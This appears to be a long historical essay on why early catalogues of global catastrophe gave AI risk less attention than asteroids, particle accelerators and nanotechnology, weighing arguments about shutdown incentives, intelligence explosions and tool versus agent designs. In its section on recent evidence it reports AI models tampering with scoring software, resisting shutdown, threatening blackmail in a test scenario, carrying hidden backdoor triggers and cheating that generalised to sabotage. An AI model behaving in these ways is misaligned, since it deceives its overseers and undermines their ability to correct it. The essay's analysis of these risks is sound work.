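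The obvious remedy is to design a machine that lets people switch it off, but Burden and colleagues describe later work by Nate Soares and others that found this surprisingly hard. Suppose a robot gets one point for each game it wins and is expected to win 100 more. If its designers give no points for shutdown, it has a reason to avoid being switched off. If they give 200, it has a reason to misbehave until somebody presses the button. If they give exactly 100, both of those reasons disappear, but the robot now has a reason to gamble. A reckless scheme with a one in ten chance of 1,000 wins, and a shutdown worth 100 points otherwise, is worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 190 points, compared with 100 for playing normally.

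People may not build machines that plan in this way. Burden and colleagues note that humans often act out of anger or sadness and don't obviously maximise anything, so human-level intelligence doesn't require maximising. The chess programs of 2008 also played better than any person without resisting being unplugged, because they had no information about plugs and could only make chess moves. Omohundro's conclusion applies to a machine that can predict what will happen to it and act on the prediction.

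Bostrom had suggested in 2003 that even an isolated superintelligence might escape by persuading its handlers to release it, and he cited "preliminary experimental evidence". This evidence came from typed conversations, which Yudkowsky kept secret, in which he played the machine, so it showed at most that one person could persuade another.

### Why the harm would be global

A fault in one bridge doesn't bring down others, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave several reasons to think the damage from a faulty AI would not stay contained. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so one AI could quickly become many. Bostrom thought the last stage, from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, might take days instead of years. He also thought a superintelligence could probably develop weapons capable of safely disarming a nuclear power. By the time anyone noticed a problem, there might be no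 rival machine or army strong enough to intervene.

Yudkowsky explained the possible speed by comparing AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Suppose each improvement that a machine makes to itself leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is less than 1, the total is limited:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement starts a series of about 1,667, including itself, and then the process stops, whereas if *k* is 1.0006, the process never stops by itself. A tiny change in the machine can therefore determine whether the improvements end. Yudkowsky added that slow progress in AI research doesn't imply that a finished AI would be slow, noting that the reactor took years to develop but the reactions inside it were almost instantaneous.

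Fermi had calculated that the reactor would reach *k* = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of graphite and uranium. Yudkowsky had no such calculation for AI, and he acknowledged that he was giving an opinion when he called sharp jumps in intelligence likely. He had shown that an explosion was possible if *k* exceeded 1, but he had no way to tell whether *k* would.

### Hibbard's objection

Hibbard read the draft chapter and objected at once. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that the machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face. On this view, a machine that unintelligent would be no threat.

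In a message to a mailing list that June, Hibbard quoted and replied to Yudkowsky's answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a human smile from a smiley, but said this wasn't the issue. A machine might learn from pictures of human smiles, marked good, and pictures of dogs, cats and boats, marked bad. "Human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit these examples. When the machine later sees a smiley, nothing in the new picture shows which rule its makers had in mind. A cleverer machine would see the difference between the pictures more clearly, but still might not classify them as its makers wanted.

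Hibbard had already given up his 2001 idea of fixing the machine's recognition of happiness in advance. He replied that people agree almost unanimously that a smiley isn't human, so designers could reward the machine for classifying things as people do. Yudkowsky thought this approach would still have the same problem, because a machine rewarded for human agreement might build microscopic loudspeakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

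Hibbard and Yudkowsky were both partly right. Today's language models classify most things roughly as people do, and they can explain why filling the galaxy with smiley faces would be bad. Hibbard expected this, and Yudkowsky's example made it sound harder than it was. But a model can represent what people want and still do something else. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR found that some leading models raised their scores on programming tasks by tampering with the scoring software. When METR asked one of these models whether the user had intended this, it answered no.

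Hibbard never thought the danger was imaginary. In a later book on ethical AI, Hibbard (2014) warned that safety constraints on competing systems might be hard to enforce.

### Tools and agents

In 2012, four years after the 2008 volume, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a long critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky had discussed the matter with many of the institute's supporters. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he wrote that the institute's argument had always seemed to him to be "skipping important steps". The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

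Karnofsky thought the largest gap was the assumption that a very intelligent machine would act by itself. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. He called such a program a *tool*. An *agent* would make the same calculation and then carry out the result. Since programmers can usually separate the calculating from the acting, he saw no reason a superintelligent program couldn't stop after displaying its answer. It would not be trying to change anything in the world, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone or prevent its own shutdown. He complained that Omohundro had simply assumed the machine would be an agent.

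Karnofsky, who made the tool argument, thought a superintelligent agent would be dangerous. He imagined that the institute built one it believed to be friendly, after 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked the reasoning. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

He also considered the reply that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of competitors. He thought anyone so reckless would also ignore safety theory, so the right response was to stop them with security measures. This may be good advice about where to spend money, but in giving it he accepted that the danger could arise.

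Karnofsky was right that tools were possible but wrong to treat them as the default. By 2026, companies were selling AI agents that wrote and ran programs, used websites and worked for hours at a time. Customers bought them largely because reading and approving every proposed action takes so long. Many of these products can still work more like the tools he described by asking for permission before each step, but people often turn that setting off.

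By then he had long since changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) listed AI risk among the subjects on which his views had changed "fairly dramatically". He had first guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying but weren't bothering to explain them, and he had thought the difference between tools and agents was likely to be one of those reasons. His scepticism had therefore rested partly on an argument he had supplied for them. He stopped believing that they had such reasons as he got to know the researchers better.

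In a later interview, Karnofsky also dropped the requirement for superintelligence. According to 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, he argued that machines with human-level abilities could gain enormous influence if the world's computers could run tens or hundreds of billions of them. This path to catastrophe depends less on Yudkowsky's sudden intelligence explosion, but it needs a great deal of hardware.

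### Capability and power

The best-known recent sceptics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, object to the step that Bostrom assumed in 2002. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes what a system can do from its power to change its surroundings. People can let a system become more capable while limiting that power. They can audit and monitor it, give it access only to what it needs for its task, and install automatic cut-offs like household circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's future work to be controlling AI.

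They also doubt that a paperclip machine would ever be given enough control to cause a catastrophe. A robot that broke traffic laws or stole to fetch paperclips quickly would soon be taken out of use, and companies would give important work only to systems that had behaved well in less important tasks. They favour making society more resilient to accidents and attacks, and think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse.

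Their distinction is useful because it turns a vague assumption into something that people can study and influence. But it protects against Yudkowsky's tank problem only if good behaviour in small jobs predicts good behaviour in big ones, and Yudkowsky argued that it might not. The controls also work only if organisations use them. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish replied that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China would speed AI past many of the expected obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, disputes these predictions and describes some of them as already false. The prediction about persuasion matters because a machine that could talk people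 into anything would get round many of the controls. The same reply names biology as the most concrete route to a catastrophe.

### The steps against recent evidence

Researchers have seen AI models develop harmful behaviour that no one had directly trained. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, although the training examples contained only code. Later that year, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming exercises also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

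Such tendencies can be hard to find. In another of Betley's experiments, the model misbehaved only when a request contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen almost nothing wrong.

These experiments support at least a weak form of the first step, since they show that training can produce tendencies that a model's designers did not choose and might not detect. But Betley's model misbehaved in only a minority of its answers, and nobody has found anything like a paperclip machine, which would pursue one fixed goal regardless of the consequences.

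There is now strong evidence for part of the second step, from software to effects outside its own computer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected stolen data, and Anthropic estimated that it did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers got into a small number of their targets.

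People chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. It was doing what the attackers had asked, after they told it that the work was legitimate security testing, so the case is evidence of ability but little evidence of motive. Yudkowsky had warned in his draft against confusing the two. He gave the example of someone who reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, without asking whether the superintelligence would want to bake them.

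There is much less evidence for his biological route. AI systems can now predict the shapes of most proteins and help scientists design new ones, which was the first stage of his scenario. The later stages, in which proteins from a mail-order laboratory assemble into a factory that builds better factories, are as speculative as they were in 2006.

Tests of whether people could correct a machine are harder to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 leading models from several companies in a fictional business, with access to its email. In one scenario, the model found messages showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair. Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that some models interfered with a program that was about to shut them down before they had finished a task, occasionally even when they had been told to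 allow the shutdown.

This is close to what Omohundro predicted, since the shutdown would have prevented the model from finishing its work. But Anthropic had built its scenario to leave the model few other options, and a model trained on many thrillers may simply have continued the story. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the Palisade test with instructions that clearly put shutdown ahead of the task, the resistance disappeared, so unclear instructions may explain much of it. People could end any of these experiments whenever they liked. Researchers have observed attempts to avoid correction, but the claim that a machine could succeed against people determined to stop it still rests on argument.

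The last step, from a local failure to a global one, also still rests on argument. Companies run enormous numbers of copies of the same model, so a fault in one could appear in all of them at once, as Bostrom's remark about copying implied. No experiment has shown how such a fault would kill people throughout the world. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter either, but scientists can model one using measurements of how smoke, sunlight and crops behave. No one has comparable measurements of how a machine more capable than people would behave, or of how well people would resist it.

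## The preference for hazards with precedents and known frequencies

Early writers on global catastrophe may have preferred hazards with a history. Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid of a given size will strike the Earth by counting craters on the Earth and the Moon and tracking the rocks that cross the Earth's orbit. Nobody in 2004 could make a similar estimate for AI, because no machine had ever attempted a takeover.

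A hazard is easier to write about when it has happened before. In 1908 an asteroid about fifty metres across exploded over Siberia and, according to Parson, destroyed a fifty-kilometre circle of forest. Researchers can measure that damage and, by studying other impacts, estimate that such events occur once every few centuries. A writer also knows whom to consult and can recommend policies that others have already designed. When Posner was writing, NASA was spending about $4 million a year on cataloguing asteroids, and he supported two existing proposals for new telescopes.

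Posner liked to argue from past disasters. He began *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008), his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, with the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 and the Siberian asteroid. He cited Army engineers' estimate that the yearly chance of such a flood in New Orleans was 0.33 per cent, or almost 10 per cent over thirty years. But he defined his subject as disasters of "very low or unknown probability", which included hazards with no known frequency.

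### Posner's four hazards

Posner divided catastrophes into natural disasters, scientific accidents, unintended effects of ordinary human activity, and deliberate attacks, and studied one hazard of each kind at length. According to Stone, Posner counted dangerous machines among the scientific accidents but concentrated on the particle accelerator in that category.

The table compares the four hazards he kept. Its figures come from Parson and from Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on a talk Posner gave in Washington.

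| Hazard | Closest past event | Probability | Yearly US spending to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | The impact that may have killed the dinosaurs | One ten-kilometre impact every 50 to 100 million years | About $4 million |
| Accelerator accident | None | Upper limits only | None, by Posner's count |
| Abrupt climate change | Natural climate shifts in the distant past | None that Posner accepted | About $2 billion, on climate science |
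| Bioterrorism | The anthrax attack of 2001, which killed five people | None that Posner gave | About $2 billion |

Only asteroids had a known frequency. The earthquakes, volcanoes and natural pandemics that Posner dropped have much longer histories. He dropped pandemics partly because humanity had survived both the Black Death and the influenza of 1918, and partly because a germ that kills its hosts too quickly has trouble spreading. He also dismissed comets, because only about one comes dangerously close to the Earth for every hundred asteroids that do. According to Stone, Posner thought that anyone assessing threats needed a cutoff below which a threat was not worth the attention.

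Past events therefore led Posner to exclude hazards at least as often as to include them. Bostrom had argued more generally in 2002 that natural hazards were unlikely to wipe out humanity in the next century or two, because they had not done so in hundreds of thousands of years. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 100 each century, humanity's chance of lasting 2,000 centuries would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 500 million. At 1 in 1,000 it would be about 14 per cent, so the true risk is probably not much higher than 1 in 1,000 per century. Nobody can estimate the risk from an unbuilt technology this way, because humanity has no history of surviving it.

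Bostrom also warned against judging risk from past survival, because people can only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived. Even if most planets like the Earth were deadly to their inhabitants, the survivors would look back on a safe past. He still ranked natural disease and asteroids well below superintelligence, so his list doesn't show a preference for hazards with precedents.

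### What the asteroid figures imply about AI

The asteroid figures make a useful yardstick for AI. Suppose that a ten-kilometre asteroid strikes every 50 million years, the shorter of the two intervals, and always kills everyone. The chance of extinction by asteroid in a given century is then

100 ÷ 50,000,000 = 1 in 500,000, or 0.0002 per cent.

Now assume that superhuman AI, if anyone built it, would have a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction. For AI to be the smaller extinction risk this century, its chance of arriving would have to be below

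0.0002 per cent ÷ 0.05 = 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 25,000.

This forecast is extremely confident. Even the least favourable of Davidson's assumptions about the difficulty of AI, applied to 2004, gave an 8 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2100, which is 2,000 times the forecast's figure. Human-level AI might not lead to superhuman AI, but to explain the difference, someone would have to think that step very unlikely.

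Asteroids look like a larger danger if the comparison includes all deaths and not just extinction. The ten-kilometre asteroid can account for only a small part of Parson's figure of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, since 6.4 billion deaths every 50 million years is about 130 a year. Asteroids around two kilometres across cause more deaths on average. Posner assumed that one would kill 1.5 billion people and had a 1 in 250,000 chance of striking in any year, which averages 6,000 deaths a year.

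At 10,000 deaths a year, asteroids would kill an average of a million people per century. Under the same 5 per cent assumption, AI would have a lower expected toll only if its chance of arriving this century were below about 0.3 per cent. An estimate that low still requires much more confidence than Posner's view that AI was "several generations" away.

Expected deaths alone don't determine how much to spend on a risk. As Parson pointed out, if nothing can reduce a risk, nothing should be spent on it, however terrible it is. Astronomers knew what they would do with a few million dollars, while hardly anybody in 2004 could have said what the same money would buy in AI safety. This is a decent reason to recommend spending less on AI, but not to leave it out of a survey of dangers, whose readers want to know how large each one is.

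### The objection to invented numbers

Nobody measured the 5 per cent in that calculation, and several critics complained that Posner invented probabilities, which can be used to justify almost anything. The Crooked Timber blog post *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) said that he typically "slaps probabilities on things in order to justify some policy". It quoted his 2004 discussion of preventive war, in which he supposed a 0.5 probability that an enemy would attack later and do 100 units of damage, giving an expected damage of 50 units.

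Parson showed how easily someone could reverse Posner's conclusion about the accelerator. Posner included about $500 million for the risk of destroying the Earth and estimated that running the accelerator would cost society $100 million more than it was worth. If he had used a lower estimate of that risk, from physicists at the European laboratory CERN, the $500 million would have fallen to $10 million and the accelerator would have been worth running. But if he had valued the research at $200 million a year instead of $250 million, it would not have been worth building even with no risk. Parson thought changes like these were easy to defend.

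Posner's figure for bioterrorism was just as flexible. He estimated that an attack killing 100 million Americans would cost $1 quadrillion, and divided the government's $2 billion of yearly spending on the threat by that loss to get 1 in 500,000. He argued that the government was spending too little unless the true yearly chance was that low, but did not say what he thought the true chance was. *Reason* objected that intelligence work, military operations and ordinary medical research also protect against such an attack, and guessed that counting them would put the figure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

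Critics have made the same complaint about AI. An article in Communications of the ACM argued that much of the case for danger from superintelligence rests on "mere logical possibility", and that a sensible response needs a good estimate of the risk. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had raised a similar problem in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, his 2005 review of Posner for Issues in Science and Technology. He asked how anyone can know that society is doing too little about some of these risks and too much about others if nobody knows how big they are.

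Bostrom argued in 2002 that people have to act on their best current estimate, even if it is subjective. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still considered it to have been a risk, because the people deciding whether to go ahead didn't know that. A writer who leaves AI out because they refuse to give it a probability treats it the same way as a hazard whose probability is negligible.

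Bostrom was right that nobody can avoid making a judgement, but this doesn't make an invented number any more accurate. It helps to see how far the answer depends on it:

| Assumed chance that superhuman AI causes extinction | Chance of arrival below which asteroids are the larger extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 1 in a million | Asteroids are larger even if AI is certain to arrive |

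The comparison has force against a writer who was merely doubtful about AI, though not against one who was almost sure that superhuman AI would be harmless. It is hard to see what evidence could have justified that much confidence in 2004.

Posner had a method that suited AI quite well. His "inverse cost-benefit analysis", which he applied to bioterrorism, divides the money spent on preventing a hazard by the loss it would cause, which gives the probability implied by that spending. Public spending on preventing an AI catastrophe was presumably close to nothing in 2004, so the implied probability would have been close to zero. Posner could then have asked whether the true chance was that small, without claiming to know what it was.

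### Learning from experience

Psychologists have a more general explanation for why people overlook dangers that have never happened. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit called the *availability heuristic*. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gives the example that most people guess more English words start with R than have it as their third letter. The reverse is true, but words that start with R are much easier to recall. In a 1978 experiment, people thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about sixteen times as many. A later study found that such mistakes closely matched how often newspapers reported each cause of death.

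People who live on flood plains make a similar mistake. Many refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, and they tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. Dams and levees can raise the average yearly damage. They stop the small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through does far more harm. Yudkowsky suggested that people may likewise underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. The nearest case may be the eruption of the Toba volcano, which perhaps left only a few thousand people alive, but it happened about 75,000 years ago, so no memory of it survives.

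Bostrom applied the idea to whole cultures. Societies learned to deal with dangerous animals, car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error. Even the worst of these disasters left plenty of people to work out what had gone wrong and do better next time, but an extinction would leave no one to learn from it.

Posner knew about this problem. Fischhoff quotes him as writing that "it is difficult for people to take [events] seriously" when they have no historical record. But knowing about a bias may not protect anyone from it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after a disaster that everyone should have seen it coming. Among people who learned that a flood had happened, 57 per cent judged a city negligent for failing to prevent it. The researchers warned another group to avoid hindsight bias, and 56 per cent of them still blamed the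 city.

Availability doesn't explain why the catalogues neglected AI in particular, though it is a good explanation for why the public rarely thinks about extinction. Posner gave many pages to an accelerator accident in 2004, when hardly anyone had one in mind. Fischhoff noted that disaster films had made many of Posner's catastrophes easy to imagine, and that people had trouble mainly with the probabilities. Almost everyone could picture a killer robot, so robots should have received considerable attention if ease of imagination had determined what the catalogues covered.

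### What Posner knew about

Peter's guess that law and economics had little to offer on AI doesn't fit Posner's view of technological dangers in general. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner wrote that people could not leave the necessary measures to scientists and that the role of law and the social sciences was "crucial". Peter's review also contains a way for an economist to approach AI. He criticised Posner for neglecting incentives, including scientists' incentive to dismiss concerns about harm from their own research, which AI researchers presumably share.

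A more convincing version of Peter's guess is that Posner wrote least about AI because it had the least research for him to summarise. He wasn't an expert on asteroids, particle physics, the climate or viruses either, so he had to rely on other people's research. Parson complained that long passages of the book read like an "unprocessed summary of sources" by a team of assistants. For asteroids, Posner could use astronomers' counts, and for the accelerator he had two safety reviews by physicists. Economists had published estimates of the cost of climate change, and he used one of $4 trillion over the next century. For AI he would have found predictions by enthusiasts such as Moravec, but no comparable study of the risk.

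This reason is still an inference, but it fits Posner's four choices better than a preference for precedents does. It also loosely fits the other catalogues. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who took AI most seriously, both knew a good deal about computing, while Rees, a cosmologist, described the accelerator accident clearly enough for Posner to quote him. With so few writers, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

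### A hazard with no precedent

Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together, is the best test of whether a hazard needed a precedent to be taken seriously. Some people feared a chain reaction that would begin with a *strangelet*, a lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until the Earth had shrunk to a sphere about a hundred metres across. No one has observed stable strange matter or an accident of this kind.

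Physicists could still estimate how likely a collider disaster was, because similar collisions happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have struck the Moon for about five billion years, and the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them. According to *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the laboratory's own safety assessment, the Moon has been through vastly more collisions than the collider would ever produce. If the total was equivalent to 50,000 complete runs of the experiment, and each run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the Moon would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving.

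The collisions are not exactly alike, however. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet would fly off at great speed and might break up before doing any harm. In the collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the CERN assessment, noted that the Moon's survival alone limited the chance of destroying the Earth to about one in a thousand over five years. The CERN physicists used further evidence to lower this limit to 1 in 500 million a year.

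Brookhaven's own limits on the risk depended heavily on what its physicists assumed about strangelets. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent listed three of these limits for the planned ten years of operation: about 1 in 5 billion, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000. Kent argued in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the Moon's survival gives no useful limit under the most cautious assumptions. Posner simply picked his figure of 1 in 10 million a year from between the two teams' estimates.

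He improvised even more freely about another fear, that an accelerator might trigger a collapse of empty space and destroy the universe. According to Stone, he argued that intelligent life very probably exists elsewhere, so some more advanced civilisation would already have built such a machine, and the universe is still here. The argument has the flaw Bostrom warned about, because nobody would be around to notice if the universe had been destroyed.

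Posner clearly didn't need a precedent, or even an agreed probability. But physicists had calculated the strangelet estimates from measurements, so Kent could check the reasoning and find mistakes. Any estimate for AI lacked this basis, since superintelligence has no natural equivalent of cosmic rays striking the Moon. Among explanations based on precedents and frequencies, this difference is the most plausible reason Posner studied the collider and not AI.

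It is a poor justification, though. The calculations gave upper limits on the danger from the collider, and most experts thought the true chance was extremely small. No one had an upper limit for AI, which is a reason for more concern. A simpler explanation for Posner's choice is that the collider was already running and Brookhaven wanted to upgrade it, so somebody had to decide whether it was safe, while he thought AI was a long way off.

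### AI on the official lists

AI eventually joined the official lists of global dangers even though it had no precedent or known frequency. One of the best-known lists accompanies the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. *Climate change and nuclear tensions push "Doomsday Clock" at 3 minutes* (The Watchers, January 2015) described the clock as covering nuclear weapons, climate change and new technologies in the life sciences.

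A year later, the official statement, *It is still three minutes to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), named AI in one sentence, along with biotechnology and cyber threats, as a possible source of "global-scale risk". The board that sets the clock was thinking particularly of robotic weapons. It gave no estimate and cited no accident, but argued that technology was advancing faster than society's ability to control it.

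The board had more evidence to consider after chatbots became widely available. In *A moment of historic danger* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), it pointed to dramatic progress in AI that generates text and to respected experts who feared that further progress might threaten humanity's existence, but it called this fear "highly contested". Two years later, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) discussed AI in much more detail. It covered new germs that people might design with AI, the use of AI in systems that control nuclear weapons, and fake videos that make it harder for societies to deal with other problems. It did not discuss machines that pursue goals of their own.

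The World Economic Forum compiles its *Global Risks Report* largely from a survey of experts. In the 2024 edition, about 1,500 respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" sixth among the most severe risks of the next ten years, but 29th for the next two. The ranking is evidence of what the respondents feared, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because "adverse outcomes" can include almost anything that goes wrong with AI.

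The British government published its first National Risk Register in 2008, the same year as Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, and did not include AI. The 2023 edition did, listing misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness among the possible harms. For most emergencies in the register, such as floods and pandemics, officials estimate how likely a bad case is and how much damage it would do. They classed AI as a "chronic" risk, a category they describe but do not score this way.

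## Which reasons explain the difference between AI and nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a useful test of the five explanations because it shared most of AI's handicaps. Around 2000, nobody had built a machine that could copy itself atom by atom, and experts disagreed about whether anybody would. Novelists liked the idea, and no such machine had ever caused a disaster. Yet in his 2002 list of sudden extinctions, Bostrom gave nanotechnology about 595 words over two entries and superintelligence about 90. A reason that applies equally to both technologies can't explain that difference.

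### What nanotechnology had

The American engineer Eric Drexler described the danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined a microscopic machine that builds a copy of itself in a thousand seconds, after which both machines build copies, and so on. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, so by then there would be

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines.

Drexler estimated that self-replicating nanomachines would weigh a ton within a day and outweigh the Earth within two, if they hadn't run out of raw material long before. Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) quotes his warning that such artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, Drexler spent only two paragraphs and a footnote on grey goo, but magazines soon spread the idea.

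Bostrom could explain the danger of nanotechnology in two paragraphs because readers already knew that bacteria eat and multiply. They could see how nanomachines would act on the physical world and why the harm would spread everywhere. To describe deliberate misuse, he only had to suppose that a malicious person would release the nanomachines, whereas for AI he had to explain how a machine could come to have harmful goals of its own.

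Drexler's scenario was also definite enough for people to do calculations about it, while nobody had comparable figures for a machine takeover. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Robert Freitas pointed out that machines eating the biosphere would give off heat. He estimated that a swarm slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need about twenty months to finish, and that a faster one would be easier to detect.

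Drexler had started the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. In February 1999 it held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, where Drexler and others drafted safety guidelines. The institute modelled these on the rules that biologists had adopted for gene-splicing almost 25 years earlier. The main rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Designers could make them depend on an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, or encrypt their instructions so that any copying error would scramble all of them. The participants did not endorse a treaty. They worried that if a ban were 99.99 per cent effective, the remaining 0.01 per cent would develop the technology anyway.

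This work gave catalogue writers safeguards to report. Bostrom's entry on grey goo lists several much like those in the guidelines, including reliance on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild. He had presented an earlier version of his paper at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and he thanked Freitas and Pat Parker, one of the Monterey participants, for their help. These contacts may partly explain how much space he gave nanotechnology. But he also knew people who worked on AI safety. He thanked Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, and referred readers to a draft by Yudkowsky on how to make AI friendly.

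Nanotechnology became famous mostly later. Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about swarms of tiny evolving robots, in November 2002, after Bostrom's paper had appeared. The following year, as Physics World recalled, comments by the Prince of Wales led to banner headlines about grey goo. The British government then commissioned a review from the country's leading scientific and engineering academies. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, 2004), came out in July 2004, too late to influence Leslie, Bostrom or Rees. The academies mainly wanted urgent research into the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, very fine particles that companies already made, and discussed self-copying robots in an annex.

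### Six hazards and five reasons

The table compares six hazards as they looked around 2003. The answers are rough, and some are debatable.

| Hazard | Far off? | Long record of broken promises? | Familiar from fiction? | Steps to catastrophe unclear? | No precedent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engineered pathogens | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
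| Accelerator accidents | No | No | Slightly | No | Yes |
| Nuclear war | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Asteroids | No | No | Yes | No | No |

An association with science fiction doesn't explain why early writers treated AI differently from the other risks. Hollywood released two films about asteroid and comet impacts in 1998 alone, and astronomers still went on counting asteroids. The lack of a precedent doesn't explain it either, because a catastrophe caused by nanotechnology or a particle accelerator would also have been unprecedented, though physicists had at least calculated upper limits on the accelerator risk.

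Distance in time separates AI and nanotechnology from the other four hazards. This explanation fits Posner well, since he set both technologies aside for much the same reason. It doesn't fit Leslie, who thought computers were the nearer threat and put grey goo centuries away. It also can't explain why Bostrom wrote so much more about nanotechnology than about AI.

Two columns distinguish AI from everything else: the broken promises and the unclear steps. The broken promises are the weaker explanation, because the catalogue writers hardly mentioned them and nanotechnology also had expert doubters. Joy recalled that conversations with physicists around 1990 had convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In August 2004, Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* explained one difficulty: other molecules constantly bombard anything so small and knock it about.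 The catalogues included nanotechnology despite such doubts, so expert doubt alone was probably not enough to keep a hazard out.

The unclear steps are therefore the best explanation for the difference in the space given to AI and nanotechnology, though not by a wide margin. AI is the only hazard with a "yes" in either column, so we can't tell from the table which of the two factors mattered more.

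The evidence is also thin. The comparison of word counts depends on a single paper, and its author ranked badly programmed superintelligence above grey goo despite giving it fewer words. By 2008 the difference in length had reversed, and AI had the longer chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume. *End of the world?* (2003), the physicist Robert Park's review of Rees's *Our Final Century* for Issues in Science and Technology, lists nanomachines, superintelligent computers and engineered germs among Rees's main concerns. According to Park, Rees admitted that grey goo was a remote possibility but argued that one should multiply the small probability by the number of people who might die. Rees could have applied the same reasoning to superintelligence without knowing how it would kill anyone.

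### People who took both seriously

Joy's essay in *Wired* shows how someone who knew the technology well could change his mind. Joy had always thought that sentient robots belonged to science fiction, and in decades of writing software and designing chips he had never felt that he was building an intelligent machine. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil after a conference and was surprised to hear him argue that such robots were a near-term possibility.

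The following summer a physicist told Joy that engineers could now make circuits out of individual molecules. Joy had expected improvements in chips to slow down around 2010. Now he expected them to continue for another thirty years and produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is roughly what doubling every eighteen months would give. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. The same news revived his fears about nanotechnology.

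Joy had been unworried largely because he thought intelligent machines were far off. He had known stories about murderous robots for years, but he began to worry only when he thought the hardware was coming. His inference had the same gap as Moravec's, since a fast enough computer doesn't write its own software. Joy had struggled for his whole career to make programs reliable, but he took that difficulty as a reason to doubt that people would control something much more complicated.

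His forecast about hardware was more accurate than his reason for it. Manufacturers kept improving silicon chips and learned to run very large numbers of calculations in parallel, but molecular circuits did not become a major industry.

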